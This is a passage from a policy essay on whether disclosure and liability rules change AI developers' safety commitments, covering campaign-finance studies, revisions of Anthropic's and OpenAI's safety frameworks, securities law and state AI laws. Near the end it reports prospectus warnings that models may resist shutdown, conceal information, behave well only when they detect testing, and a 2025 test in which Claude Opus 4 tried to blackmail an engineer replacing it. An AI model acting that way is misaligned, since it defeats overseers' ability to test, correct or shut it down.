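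### What French candidates wrote

Neither of these studies covered what politicians promised. France's 1995 ban on company donations provides more direct evidence on this. Every candidate for the National Assembly may write a two-page manifesto, which the state mails to voters. In *Corporate Donations and Political Rhetoric*, Cagé, Le Pennec and Mougin (2021) collected more than 10,000 manifestos from the 1993 and 1997 elections. Among candidates who ran both times, they compared those who had lost company donations with those who had never received any.

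Candidates who lost more in company donations wrote less about their own districts. For a loss of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely donations varied between candidates), mentions of local places fell by about 18 percent and mentions of national politics rose by about 4 percent. The balance between the two shifted by 16 percent of a standard deviation. *How Bans on Corporate Political Donations Influence Campaign Platforms* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, gives the shift as 13 percent. The candidates also wrote less about the economy and more about social issues. Candidates outside the main parties used more extreme language, on both the left and the right.

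These effects can arise without a corrupt bargain. Most of the donors were small local businesses, such as plumbing firms, and 84 percent of them gave to only one candidate. Candidates who hoped for their money had a reason to think about local trade. When that money disappeared, some candidates seem to have turned to their parties and to committed supporters, who cared more about national politics.

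The French ban changed what candidates wrote, especially those with almost no chance of winning, but it had no significant effect on what elected members asked ministers or said in debates. This distinction between statements and conduct matters for AI developers.

Cagé and colleagues couldn't properly check whether the two groups of candidates followed similar trends before 1993, because France had changed its campaign finance rules several times in the preceding years. France also cut its campaign spending limit between the two elections. The researchers expected the cut to affect all candidates equally, but those with company money were probably more likely to have been spending near the old limit. A shortage of money doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because losing a small local donor had a stronger effect than losing a company that gave only to one party's candidates.

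### American states after *Citizens United*

The 2010 *Citizens United* ruling ended bans on companies' independent spending in about half of the states. The other states had no such ban, so researchers can use them for comparison. In *Campaign Finance Regulations And Public Policy* (2021), Gilens, Patterson and Haines compared each state that lost its ban with a weighted mix of other states whose policies had followed a similar path before the ruling.

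The states that lost their bans then adopted more policies that favored companies. Policies with little effect on companies did not shift in the same way, which makes a general conservative turn a less likely explanation. But Republicans won control of many state legislatures in November 2010, ten months after the ruling, and even a careful comparison may not fully separate the effects of the two events.

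The ruling may also have contributed to the Republican victories. In a 2016 study, Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams estimated that it raised Republicans' chances of winning state house races by about 4 percentage points. Companies could therefore have gained friendlier laws because different people won office, without changing any politician's mind.

### Does blocked money find another route?

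The legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan made the best-known argument against donation limits in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999). They compared political money to water, which has to go somewhere. They argued that a donor who can't give to a candidate will look for another way to get what they want from politics, often one that is harder for voters to see.

In 2002 Congress banned unlimited gifts to national parties, and by the 2004 election donors were giving hundreds of millions of dollars to outside groups. Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner argue in a 2015 book that strict limits on parties also make politics more extreme, because the money moves to groups with stronger ideological demands.

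La Raja and Schaffner (2012) assembled data on 49 states from 1935 to 2009 to test whether bans on company and union spending affected which party governed, how often incumbents won and how much tax companies paid. In a version of this work published in 2014, they concluded that the bans had limited effects on election outcomes. This fits poorly with the findings of Gilens and colleagues, although the two studies cover different periods. Bans may also have mattered less before 2010, when companies had fewer well-organized outside groups to give to.

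In *Citizens United, States Divided*, Spencer and Wood (2014) found that independent spending rose between 2006 and 2010 in states with and without earlier bans on corporate spending, but more than twice as much where the Supreme Court had removed a ban. This suggests the bans had reduced spending, because lifting them should have made little difference if companies had already been getting the same money into elections by other routes. However, nearly all the new money went through non-profits and political committees that made its source hard to trace. Spending from undisclosed sources has since grown to at least $4.3 billion in federal elections, by the Brennan Center's count.

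The displacement argument does little to weaken the Lithuanian result, because Baltrunaite measured who won contracts. If donors had switched to secret payments that worked just as well, they would have kept winning contracts. Individual donations also didn't rise to replace the company money. The argument weakens the Colombian study more, because hidden donors could make an effect appear where there was none. In France, party funds replaced some of the lost donations, but candidates still changed what they wrote, so the source of the money seems to have mattered as well as the amount.

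The argument is strongest against the United States copying Lithuania's ban on company donations. Lithuania also capped individual gifts and gave parties public money. A similar US ban would still let executives give unlimited sums to super PACs, as several AI investors already do.

### Why companies give so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spent so little on politics when government decisions were worth so much to them. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) answers that donations mostly don't buy policy. American defense companies gave roughly $10 million in the 2000 elections, while the government spent more than $130 billion a year on military purchases. If donations bought contracts at close to that price, every defense company would give far more. The paper also reviews about 40 earlier studies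 of votes in Congress and finds that donations usually had no significant effect. The researchers think most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics or believe in a cause.

The same puzzle applies to AI. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is a large political gift, but it is less than 0.004 percent of the company's value at its offer price. If a company could buy a favorable national law for that sum, it would have strong reason to spend ten times as much.

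This objection mainly weakens claims about Congress, where each member has one vote among hundreds and can promise a donor little. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies whose favored congressional candidates narrowly won or lost, and reported in 2020 that backing a winner brought no clear gain in share price. A Colombian mayor can award a contract to a specific donor, and the evidence of favors there is much stronger. The objection doesn't affect the French result, which can be explained without donors buying anything. The American state result could also hold, since company spending could change who wins without buying anyone's vote.

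Donations may also buy access to lawmakers. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Members of Congress or their chiefs of staff took part about 12 percent of the time when the group described its supporters as donors, but only about 2 percent of the time when it called them constituents. A meeting doesn't guarantee a favorable law, but an AI developer with a complicated technical argument might value it highly.

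### Who stops giving when gifts are public

Disclosure laws rest on the idea that donors behave differently when others can see their donations. Critics worry that some people will stop giving. Wood and Spencer (*In the Shadows of Sunlight*, 2016) tested this concern with records of individual gifts to state campaigns from 2000 to 2008. They compared donors in states that made gifts more visible with donors in states that didn't, and found a negligible deterrent effect. According to the Public Affairs Council, a trade association, the study covered 175,000 contributions in 14 states that had strengthened their rules and five that had not.

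Five states are a small comparison group, and an average can hide effects on people in unusual positions. *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (2013) found that people whose neighbors disagree with them are more likely to give less or nothing when they expect others to find out. It suggests concentrating disclosure on major donors, who also matter most in AI politics.

Political Wire's *How Democrats Are Embracing Dark Money* (2026) quotes an April 2026 New York Times report that some of the Democrats' richest supporters were concealing their gifts because they feared retribution from President Trump. These donors kept giving, but through groups that don't name them. Fear of exposure may deter small donors more than rich ones, who can hire lawyers to find another route.

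Outsiders rarely learn who uses such routes, but they did in one California case. Before the 2012 election, an Arizona non-profit gave $11 million to a campaign against a state tax increase. State regulators investigated, and after the election the case revealed the names of donors who had expected to stay anonymous. Newspapers reported that one of them, a billionaire, had publicly supported the tax.

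The political scientist Stan Oklobdzija, who studied the exposed donors, explained in the Niskanen Center's *How campaign money has changed elections after Citizens United* that anonymity lets donors follow their real preferences when they don't want their names attached to an ideological group. One list from one state can't show how common this is, but it does show that a donor's public position and private giving can differ. Disclosure is the obvious way to catch an AI company that praises a safety bill while paying for the campaign against it.

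### How companies respond to exposure

Exposure matters most to a company if customers or investors react. McDonnell and Werner's *Into the Dark* examined companies that activists had targeted with boycotts. After a boycott, a company's political action committee gave less to candidates, but its chief executive gave more personally and the company spent more on lobbying.

This is another case of displacement, this time under public pressure rather than a legal limit. Anyone who looked only at the company's committee would conclude that the boycott had made the company less politically active. The finding can't prove that executives were deliberately acting in their companies' place, because people under attack may have personal reasons to become more politically active.

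Investors' reactions are harder to predict. Werner (2017), in *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, studied an accidental disclosure of which companies had given money to the Republican Governors Association. He found that these companies' shares rose on average, relative to what market movements would have predicted. Investors may have seen the gifts as a sign of useful political connections.

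*Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) repeated Werner's test with a different leak and found the opposite. A whistleblower had revealed which companies funded the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that writes model laws for conservative state legislators, and those companies' shares fell on average. Funding the council may have been more embarrassing than funding an association of governors, but two leaks are too few to test that explanation. The two results show that investors don't reliably punish covert giving, so a disclosure rule that relied on shareholders to discourage it could encourage it instead.

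### The pledges after 6 January

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol, and that night 147 Republicans in Congress voted against accepting some of the presidential election results. Within days many large companies announced that their political action committees would suspend donations to those members or to everyone. These committees' donations are public record, so outsiders could check whether the companies kept their promises.

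Pressure from stakeholders may help explain which companies made the announcements. *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?* (Li and Disalvo, 2023) found that companies with more Democratic-leaning employees, customers and shareholders were more likely to publicly refuse to donate. Few of these people have any formal say over a company's committee, but Li and Disalvo explain in *Will Big Business Protect Democracy?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) that customers can boycott the company, investors can sell its shares and employees can quit. Employees can also stop paying into the committee, which relies on their contributions. The 2023 study can't establish that pressure caused the announcements, since executives at these companies may have held similar views.

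The promises affected donations for a while. Meli and Gawehns found in *Guardians of Democracy?* that Republicans who had supported the false claims of a stolen election received less from the committees of Fortune 500 companies in 2021.

Some companies soon resumed donations. The health insurer Cigna had promised to stop donating to officials who "encouraged or supported violence", wording that left Cigna to decide which officials it meant. Its committee was giving again by the end of the year, according to *In Bad Company*, by the advocacy group Accountable.US. *Contributions as Usual*, a study that follows donations over several election cycles, explains companies' responses as a trade-off between public reputation and access to government. The balance changes over time because public attention fades, while a company needs access for as long as a legislator stays in office.

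Even if a company keeps its promise, the effect might be limited. Li and Disalvo warn in LSE's *Stakeholder activism can have a big influence on corporate political donations* (2022) that pressure on visible donations could push companies to seek influence in less visible ways. The law keeps these committees' gifts to candidates small, so a company loses little by suspending them and can replace them with a single gift to a non-profit.

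### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies measured a developer's safety commitments, and most measured contracts, politicians or individual donors. The French manifestos are the closest evidence that money changes published positions, but the candidates who wrote them received the money, whereas a developer would give it. A limit on AI donations might therefore change what candidates say about AI, but it would change a developer's safety framework only indirectly, for example if the developer came to expect stricter laws and prepared for them.

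The contract studies apply more directly to developers' sales to governments, such as their Pentagon agreements. If the Colombian pattern held in Washington, the main concern would be large personal donations from founders, which the ban on contractors' donations doesn't cover. However, federal purchasing gets much more scrutiny than a small-town mayor's contracts, and none of the studies cited here found such favors for AI companies.

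The pledges to pause political donations after 6 January are the best guide to how companies treat their own promises. The law already made donations by the companies' committees public, so outsiders could tell if a company resumed giving. They have no similar way to check Anthropic's condition that Public First Action not use its money to influence federal elections, because the group doesn't have to publish how it spent each donor's money. A disclosure rule that covered such groups would make the condition easier to check, but it wouldn't by itself give Anthropic a reason to set such a condition.

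Pressure from employees may work better at AI developers than at an insurance company, because a few hundred researchers are hard to replace. Greg Brockman's cancelled gift is consistent with this, although he may have had other reasons. Customers who dislike one developer's politics have less leverage, because they have only a few others to choose from.

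## When a published safety commitment binds

Cigna could resume donations because its promise was loosely worded and nobody could legally enforce it. Most AI developers' safety commitments have the same weaknesses. But breaking some of them can now bring legal penalties, either because a state requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks or because the developer repeated the promise to people buying its shares.

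The table runs from the loosest kind of commitment to the tightest.

| Kind of commitment | Example | How the company can get out of it | Who can act on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | "We develop AI for the benefit of humanity" | It rarely needs to, since no event would prove a breach | Almost nobody |
| Policy the company can revise | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Publish a new version | Critics, employees and customers, without going to court |
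| Framework that a state law requires | A developer's framework under California's SB 53 | Publish a new version and explain the change | The state's attorney general |
| Statement of fact to investors | "Outside experts test every model before release" | Correct it, but only for later buyers | Shareholders and the SEC |

Even the most binding kind of commitment protects only a limited group. Shareholders who win a lawsuit recover some of what they lost on their shares, but the people the AI system harmed get nothing from that lawsuit.

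### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and several competitors later wrote similar documents. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories, and set protective measures for each. Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a catastrophe.

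The pledge became less firm in October 2024, when Anthropic added a footnote to version 2.0 allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and urge the US government to regulate.

This reasoning moved from a footnote to the introduction in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026). The policy separates what the company expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

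That could well be true, but a company in a race can nearly always point to a less careful competitor. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen," so it withdrew the pledge before it had to give anything up for that reason.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires less action from the company than the 2023 policy did, but more reporting. It added promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and other safety work, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals." The company promises to grade itself against them and keep old versions online. Given these additions, TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a personal blog, overstates the case when it argues that the pause was the only commitment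 in the 2023 policy that bound the company.

Anthropic dropped another promise with less attention. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching them. The main version history did not mention the change, though a marked-up PDF on the same page discussed it.

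A company can also alter a commitment by redefining what triggers it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for AI that could "significantly help" a team make a chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, an AI crosses the threshold only if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The first change makes the threshold harder to cross and the second makes it easier, so few outsiders could tell whether the policy became stricter.

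Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was the fourth revision in less than five months. Frequent changes aren't necessarily bad, since a company writing a policy in 2023 could hardly have anticipated the models of 2026. But readers who want to know what Anthropic has promised have to check the date of the version they are reading.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors and its changing mission

OpenAI's safety framework has included a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and not to make severe harm meaningfully more likely overall.

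When one developer invokes a clause like this, it can lead another to do the same. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, and OpenAI responds by relaxing its own safeguards a little. OpenAI is now a competitor with weaker safeguards, which gives Anthropic a reason to relax its own. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the worst developer slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

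The mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns have changed more visibly. In its return for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way." The part about openness was gone two years later. By the 2022 return, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In the return for 2024, the mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety or financial return.

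Dropping the word "safely" softened OpenAI's mission statement, and critics took this as a sign of changed priorities. But the new sentence closely follows one that OpenAI had used in its public charter since 2018, and a mission statement on a tax form has little legal force. OpenAI accepted a stricter, binding duty in October 2025, when it reorganized under terms negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.

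Anthropic states its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, which is harder to change than a policy. Willison (2026) compared copies a researcher had obtained from the state of Delaware. In the 2021 version, the company's purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement." Later versions replaced that phrase with "long term benefit." Neither phrase would help a judge decide whether Anthropic should have released a particular model.

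### What investors can sue over

US law treats a prospectus more strictly than almost anything else a company publishes. The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, gets a material fact wrong or omits a required one. Buyers generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on the statement, as The National Law Review's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains.

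Suppose a developer's prospectus says that outside experts test every model before release, but one team has skipped the tests without telling anyone. When the news comes out, shares the company sold at $83 fall to $60. A buyer could claim up to $23 a share, even though no executive lied. The company could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Buyers must sue within three years of the offering.

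After the offering, shareholders mostly sue under the fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, which also covers blog posts and speeches. They have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it and that it caused their loss. In the example above, a buyer who relied on the same claim in a later blog post would probably lose the case, because the company didn't know about the skipped tests.

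Courts dismiss investors' claims about vague praise, such as a company's statement that safety is at the heart of everything it does. They call such statements puffery and assume that no reasonable investor would buy shares because of them. Opinions also get some protection, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. An executive who writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" after the company's own testers have reported the opposite could be liable.

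A 1995 law also protects predictions and plans if meaningful warnings accompany them or the speaker didn't know they were false, but it excludes initial public offerings. A sentence like "we will test every model in 2027" would therefore have been riskier in Anthropic's prospectus than in its next annual report. Judges may still excuse a prediction in a prospectus if specific warnings surround it, which is one reason lawyers hedge so heavily there.

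Saying nothing is often safer still. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued a company whose terminals stored a high-sulfur fuel oil. The company hadn't discussed an approaching international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, and its shares fell 41 percent when it announced that customers were giving up storage space. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 the investors invoked, although a half-truth can. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake and one who tells his parents he had dessert. By this logic, a developer that publishes no test results is less exposed to such a claim than one that publishes only the tests its model passed.

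None of these rules stops a company from changing its mind. A promise is fraudulent only if the company never meant to keep it or already knew that it couldn't. If Anthropic sincerely intended to pause in 2023, an investor couldn't win a fraud case by pointing out that the company withdrew the pledge in 2026.

### Safety claims that reached court

Mining and oil companies have faced these questions after fatal accidents. Before its Upper Big Branch mine exploded in 2010, Massey Energy told investors that its miners lost less work time to injuries than the industry average. Shareholders said the company had understated its injuries and that its mines' record of serious violations didn't fit its claims about safety. A judge rejected Massey's argument that the statements were puffery. The company that had bought Massey then settled for $265 million.

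Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, went to prison for conspiring to violate mine safety rules, but a jury acquitted him of lying to investors. Those charges were based partly on a statement after the explosion that "we strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times." A claim to "strive" is hard to prove false, but the acquittal doesn't establish that such wording is always safe, because a criminal case needs much stronger proof than a civil one.

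BP promised better safety management after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. Investors complained that it had described its new safety system as covering its operations without explaining that the system didn't extend to rigs owned by contractors. The Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, was one of those rigs. A judge allowed the claim to proceed, but people who had bought shares before the 2010 explosion couldn't sue as a class because the courts found no common way to calculate their losses. BP paid $175 million to investors who bought afterwards and $525 million to the SEC. Both payments were over its statements about how much oil was leaking.

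In 2019 a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed in Brazil and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of misleading investors about the stability of its dams, partly in its sustainability reports. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023 without admitting the allegations. The case matters for AI developers because their safety frameworks and model reports, like Vale's sustainability reports, are mostly separate from their securities filings.

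In all three cases, someone could check the company's claim against records of injuries, rigs or dams. A developer that publishes the share of attacks its safeguards block is making the same kind of claim as Massey made about its injury rate. A developer that says its framework covers its models, but exempts those that only its own staff use, could face a complaint like the one against BP. The three cases came after disasters, when investors had already lost money. Before an accident, a false safety claim may not affect the share price, in which case shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

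### Whether shareholders can use these rights

Lawsuits over prospectuses usually depend on class actions. Someone who loses $4,000 won't spend hundreds of thousands on lawyers and experts, but a million people with similar losses might share the cost. The SEC used to discourage companies from going public if their rules forced shareholders into private arbitration. It dropped its opposition in September 2025, and Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer* describes SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the first large IPO issuer to adopt such rules.

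Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholders must bring claims about the prospectus in the Texas Business Court. Fraud claims under Rule 10b-5 go to arbitration in Houston. The bylaws forbid class actions in both court and arbitration, although The National Law Review notes that SpaceX itself may combine shareholders' claims into one proceeding. Shareholders must own tens of billions of dollars of stock to sue directors on the company's behalf, according to The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026).

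Lawyers quoted in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) expect challenges to these rules and warn that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. The ban on class actions in arbitration rests on fairly solid Supreme Court precedent, but the ban in court doesn't have the same support. If both bans survive, a misleading statement about xAI's safety work would be much less risky for SpaceX than a similar statement would be for Anthropic.

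Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are Delaware corporations, and Delaware restricts bylaws that would keep shareholders' claims out of its courts. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor, told The National Law Review that it is unsettled whether federal arbitration law overrides those restrictions. A company can also reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did in 2024.

### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and gave some safety frameworks legal force. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Catastrophic risks are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The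 law also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about these risks and how it manages them, unless it made the statements in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

California's SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how strict to be. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If SB 53 had existed in 2023, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its pledge to pause, but it would have had to follow the pledge until it did.

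Both recent versions of Anthropic's best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, describe it as a voluntary framework and explain that separate documents deal with legal requirements such as SB 53. California may therefore be unable to enforce the promises that attract the most attention, though the ban on misleading statements covers Anthropic's statements about catastrophic risk wherever it publishes them.

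Only California's attorney general can bring a case for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity or a court's finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. More precise wording would have made the accusation easier to judge, but would also have given OpenAI less room to defend itself.

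New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days California allows for most incidents. Its penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. California's attorney general may not learn that a developer has ignored its framework until an employee reports it or something goes wrong. An auditor could find out earlier, if the developer has to show the auditor its internal records.

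The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also involves audits, but it is voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Ignoring the accord would not itself break the law, but a company could be liable if it falsely told investors that it was complying.

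SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require developers to publish what they spend on safety, and nothing reported about the Illinois law or the accord suggests that either does. A developer could follow its framework and pass an audit without disclosing its safety budget.

### How liability changes wording

Companies have good reason to fear that optimistic language will attract lawsuits. In *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation* (2011), Jonathan Rogers, Andrew Van Buskirk and Sarah Zechman used lists of positive and negative words to measure the tone of companies' earnings announcements. Companies that shareholders later sued had used more optimistic language than others in similar financial circumstances, and plaintiffs tended to quote the more optimistic statements. The risk was even higher when executives had been selling unusual amounts of stock.

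The study can't fully separate the effect of optimistic words from that of dishonesty, since executives who are hiding bad news may also sound cheerful. But a company's lawyers can tone down its promises without settling this question.

Fear of lawsuits can also make companies warn investors more clearly. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) compares companies' risk disclosures before and after the SEC made them compulsory in 2005. When disclosure was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. The other companies largely caught up after the rule changed.

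The study's results make it harder to dismiss every long list of warnings as boilerplate. A company facing serious legal risk has reason to write specific warnings, because generic ones may not hold up in court. The study concerned warnings, though, and while a specific warning protects a company from lawsuits, a specific promise gives shareholders something to sue over. Liability could therefore make a developer's risk factors more informative and its safety commitments vaguer.

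Researchers disagree about whether liability makes companies publish less overall. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang (2018) found that companies disclosed more after their states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019), by contrast, found that companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk of securities lawsuits fell. The results may differ because the studies looked at different kinds of lawsuit. Forecasting bad news early can protect a company against a claim that it hid the news, but it does little to protect directors against a claim that they managed the company badly.

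Anthropic's prospectus is a small example of wording that changed under review. A lawyer's newsletter, The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), compared its seven drafts. One early draft calculated revenue per employee by projecting recent sales forward, while the public version used past revenue. The lawyer infers that SEC staff asked for such changes, but their letters weren't public when he wrote. He also reports that Anthropic deleted a boast about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history." IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the same phrase from the public filing, so Anthropic may have removed it from only one place. These edits concern sales, so they are little evidence of whether lawyers also softened the safety passages.

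Where no liability applies, companies can drop a promise with almost no consequences. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and another 320 stopped mentioning them without reporting an outcome. The press covered only three of the failures. Companies had received better press and higher environmental ratings when they announced their targets, but missing the targets had no noticeable effect on their ratings or share prices.

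AI developers probably get closer attention, since there are few of them and several journalists and watchdogs follow their policies. Even so, seven months passed after Anthropic's October 2024 revision before Obsolete reported that the ASL-4 promise was missing. A rule requiring companies to list the commitments they withdraw and explain why would take little effort to follow and wouldn't expose them to fraud claims for honestly changing their minds.

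### The safety passages in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people "within our organization" share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that its models could resist being shut down, conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail." *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) notes that few companies, if any, have ever warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

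Some of the less dramatic warnings are more informative about safety work. Anthropic reports that its models may recognize when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety." A model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all. Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, so a fault in one model could affect the work meant to find faults in the next. The New Republic quotes another warning that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed."

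NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic can't guarantee that its safeguards are adequate or that it will correctly identify abilities it should restrict. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

Risk factors usually describe harm in terms of its effect on the company, and these passages nearly always do. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quotes one in which models develop too quickly for the company to protect them adequately, leading to accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation that "could adversely affect our business." Anthropic also lists its concern for safety as a threat to its business, warning of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action"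 over its position (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

A company can also get into trouble by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data improperly. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle the resulting charges. Anthropic avoids this problem on hacking. NDTV Profit reports that its prospectus describes an actual case from September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in attacks on about 30 targets.

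Press accounts disagree about whether Anthropic did the same for self-preserving behavior. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes the warnings as being about future systems, while IBTimes Australia reports that some models have already behaved this way. In May 2025, Anthropic published test results in which Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. If the filing described such behavior as purely hypothetical, it left investors with an incomplete picture, although these results were public and widely reported.

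Anthropic also warns that people may use its statements about AI's dangers against it in court. Someone injured by a Claude model could quote the prospectus to show that the company knew of the danger. Frank warnings therefore protect Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits but help other people who might sue it. Its lawyers had to make the warnings specific enough to provide that protection without giving other plaintiffs too much evidence.

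This may partly explain why Mowshowitz finds the prospectus muted. He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, saying that concerns "have been raised" but not that it shares them. He thinks the company treats controlling advanced AI as a fairly ordinary engineering problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot" because it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company.

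Nolan, by contrast, calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures that any company going public has made. Comparison with other developers supports her view. Anthropic devoted 93 pages to risk factors and SpaceX 38. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) describes filings in which Meta warned about misinformation and misuse by third parties, and Alphabet wrote that AI would raise ethical issues and might have "broad effects on society." Those warnings are much milder than Anthropic's, though they are also two years older.

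Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger if the standard is what Anthropic's own people believe. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, puts it above 10 percent within the next decade. An investor who read only that AI "could pose" existential risks would have no reason to guess that the estimates were so high.

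## Would new disclosure duties change safety commitments?

Supporters of new disclosure duties expect AI developers to make stronger safety commitments once they have to publish their accounts, safety spending and political donations. These supporters are right only if all of the following are true.

1. The duty brings out something people don't already know.
2. Someone with power over the developer cares about it.
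3. That person can tell a good figure from a bad one.
4. The developer changes what it does, and not only its labels or wording.
5. The change makes its safety commitments stronger.

Even if each of these five were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The odds differ a good deal between financial accounts, safety spending and political money.

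### Is the information new?

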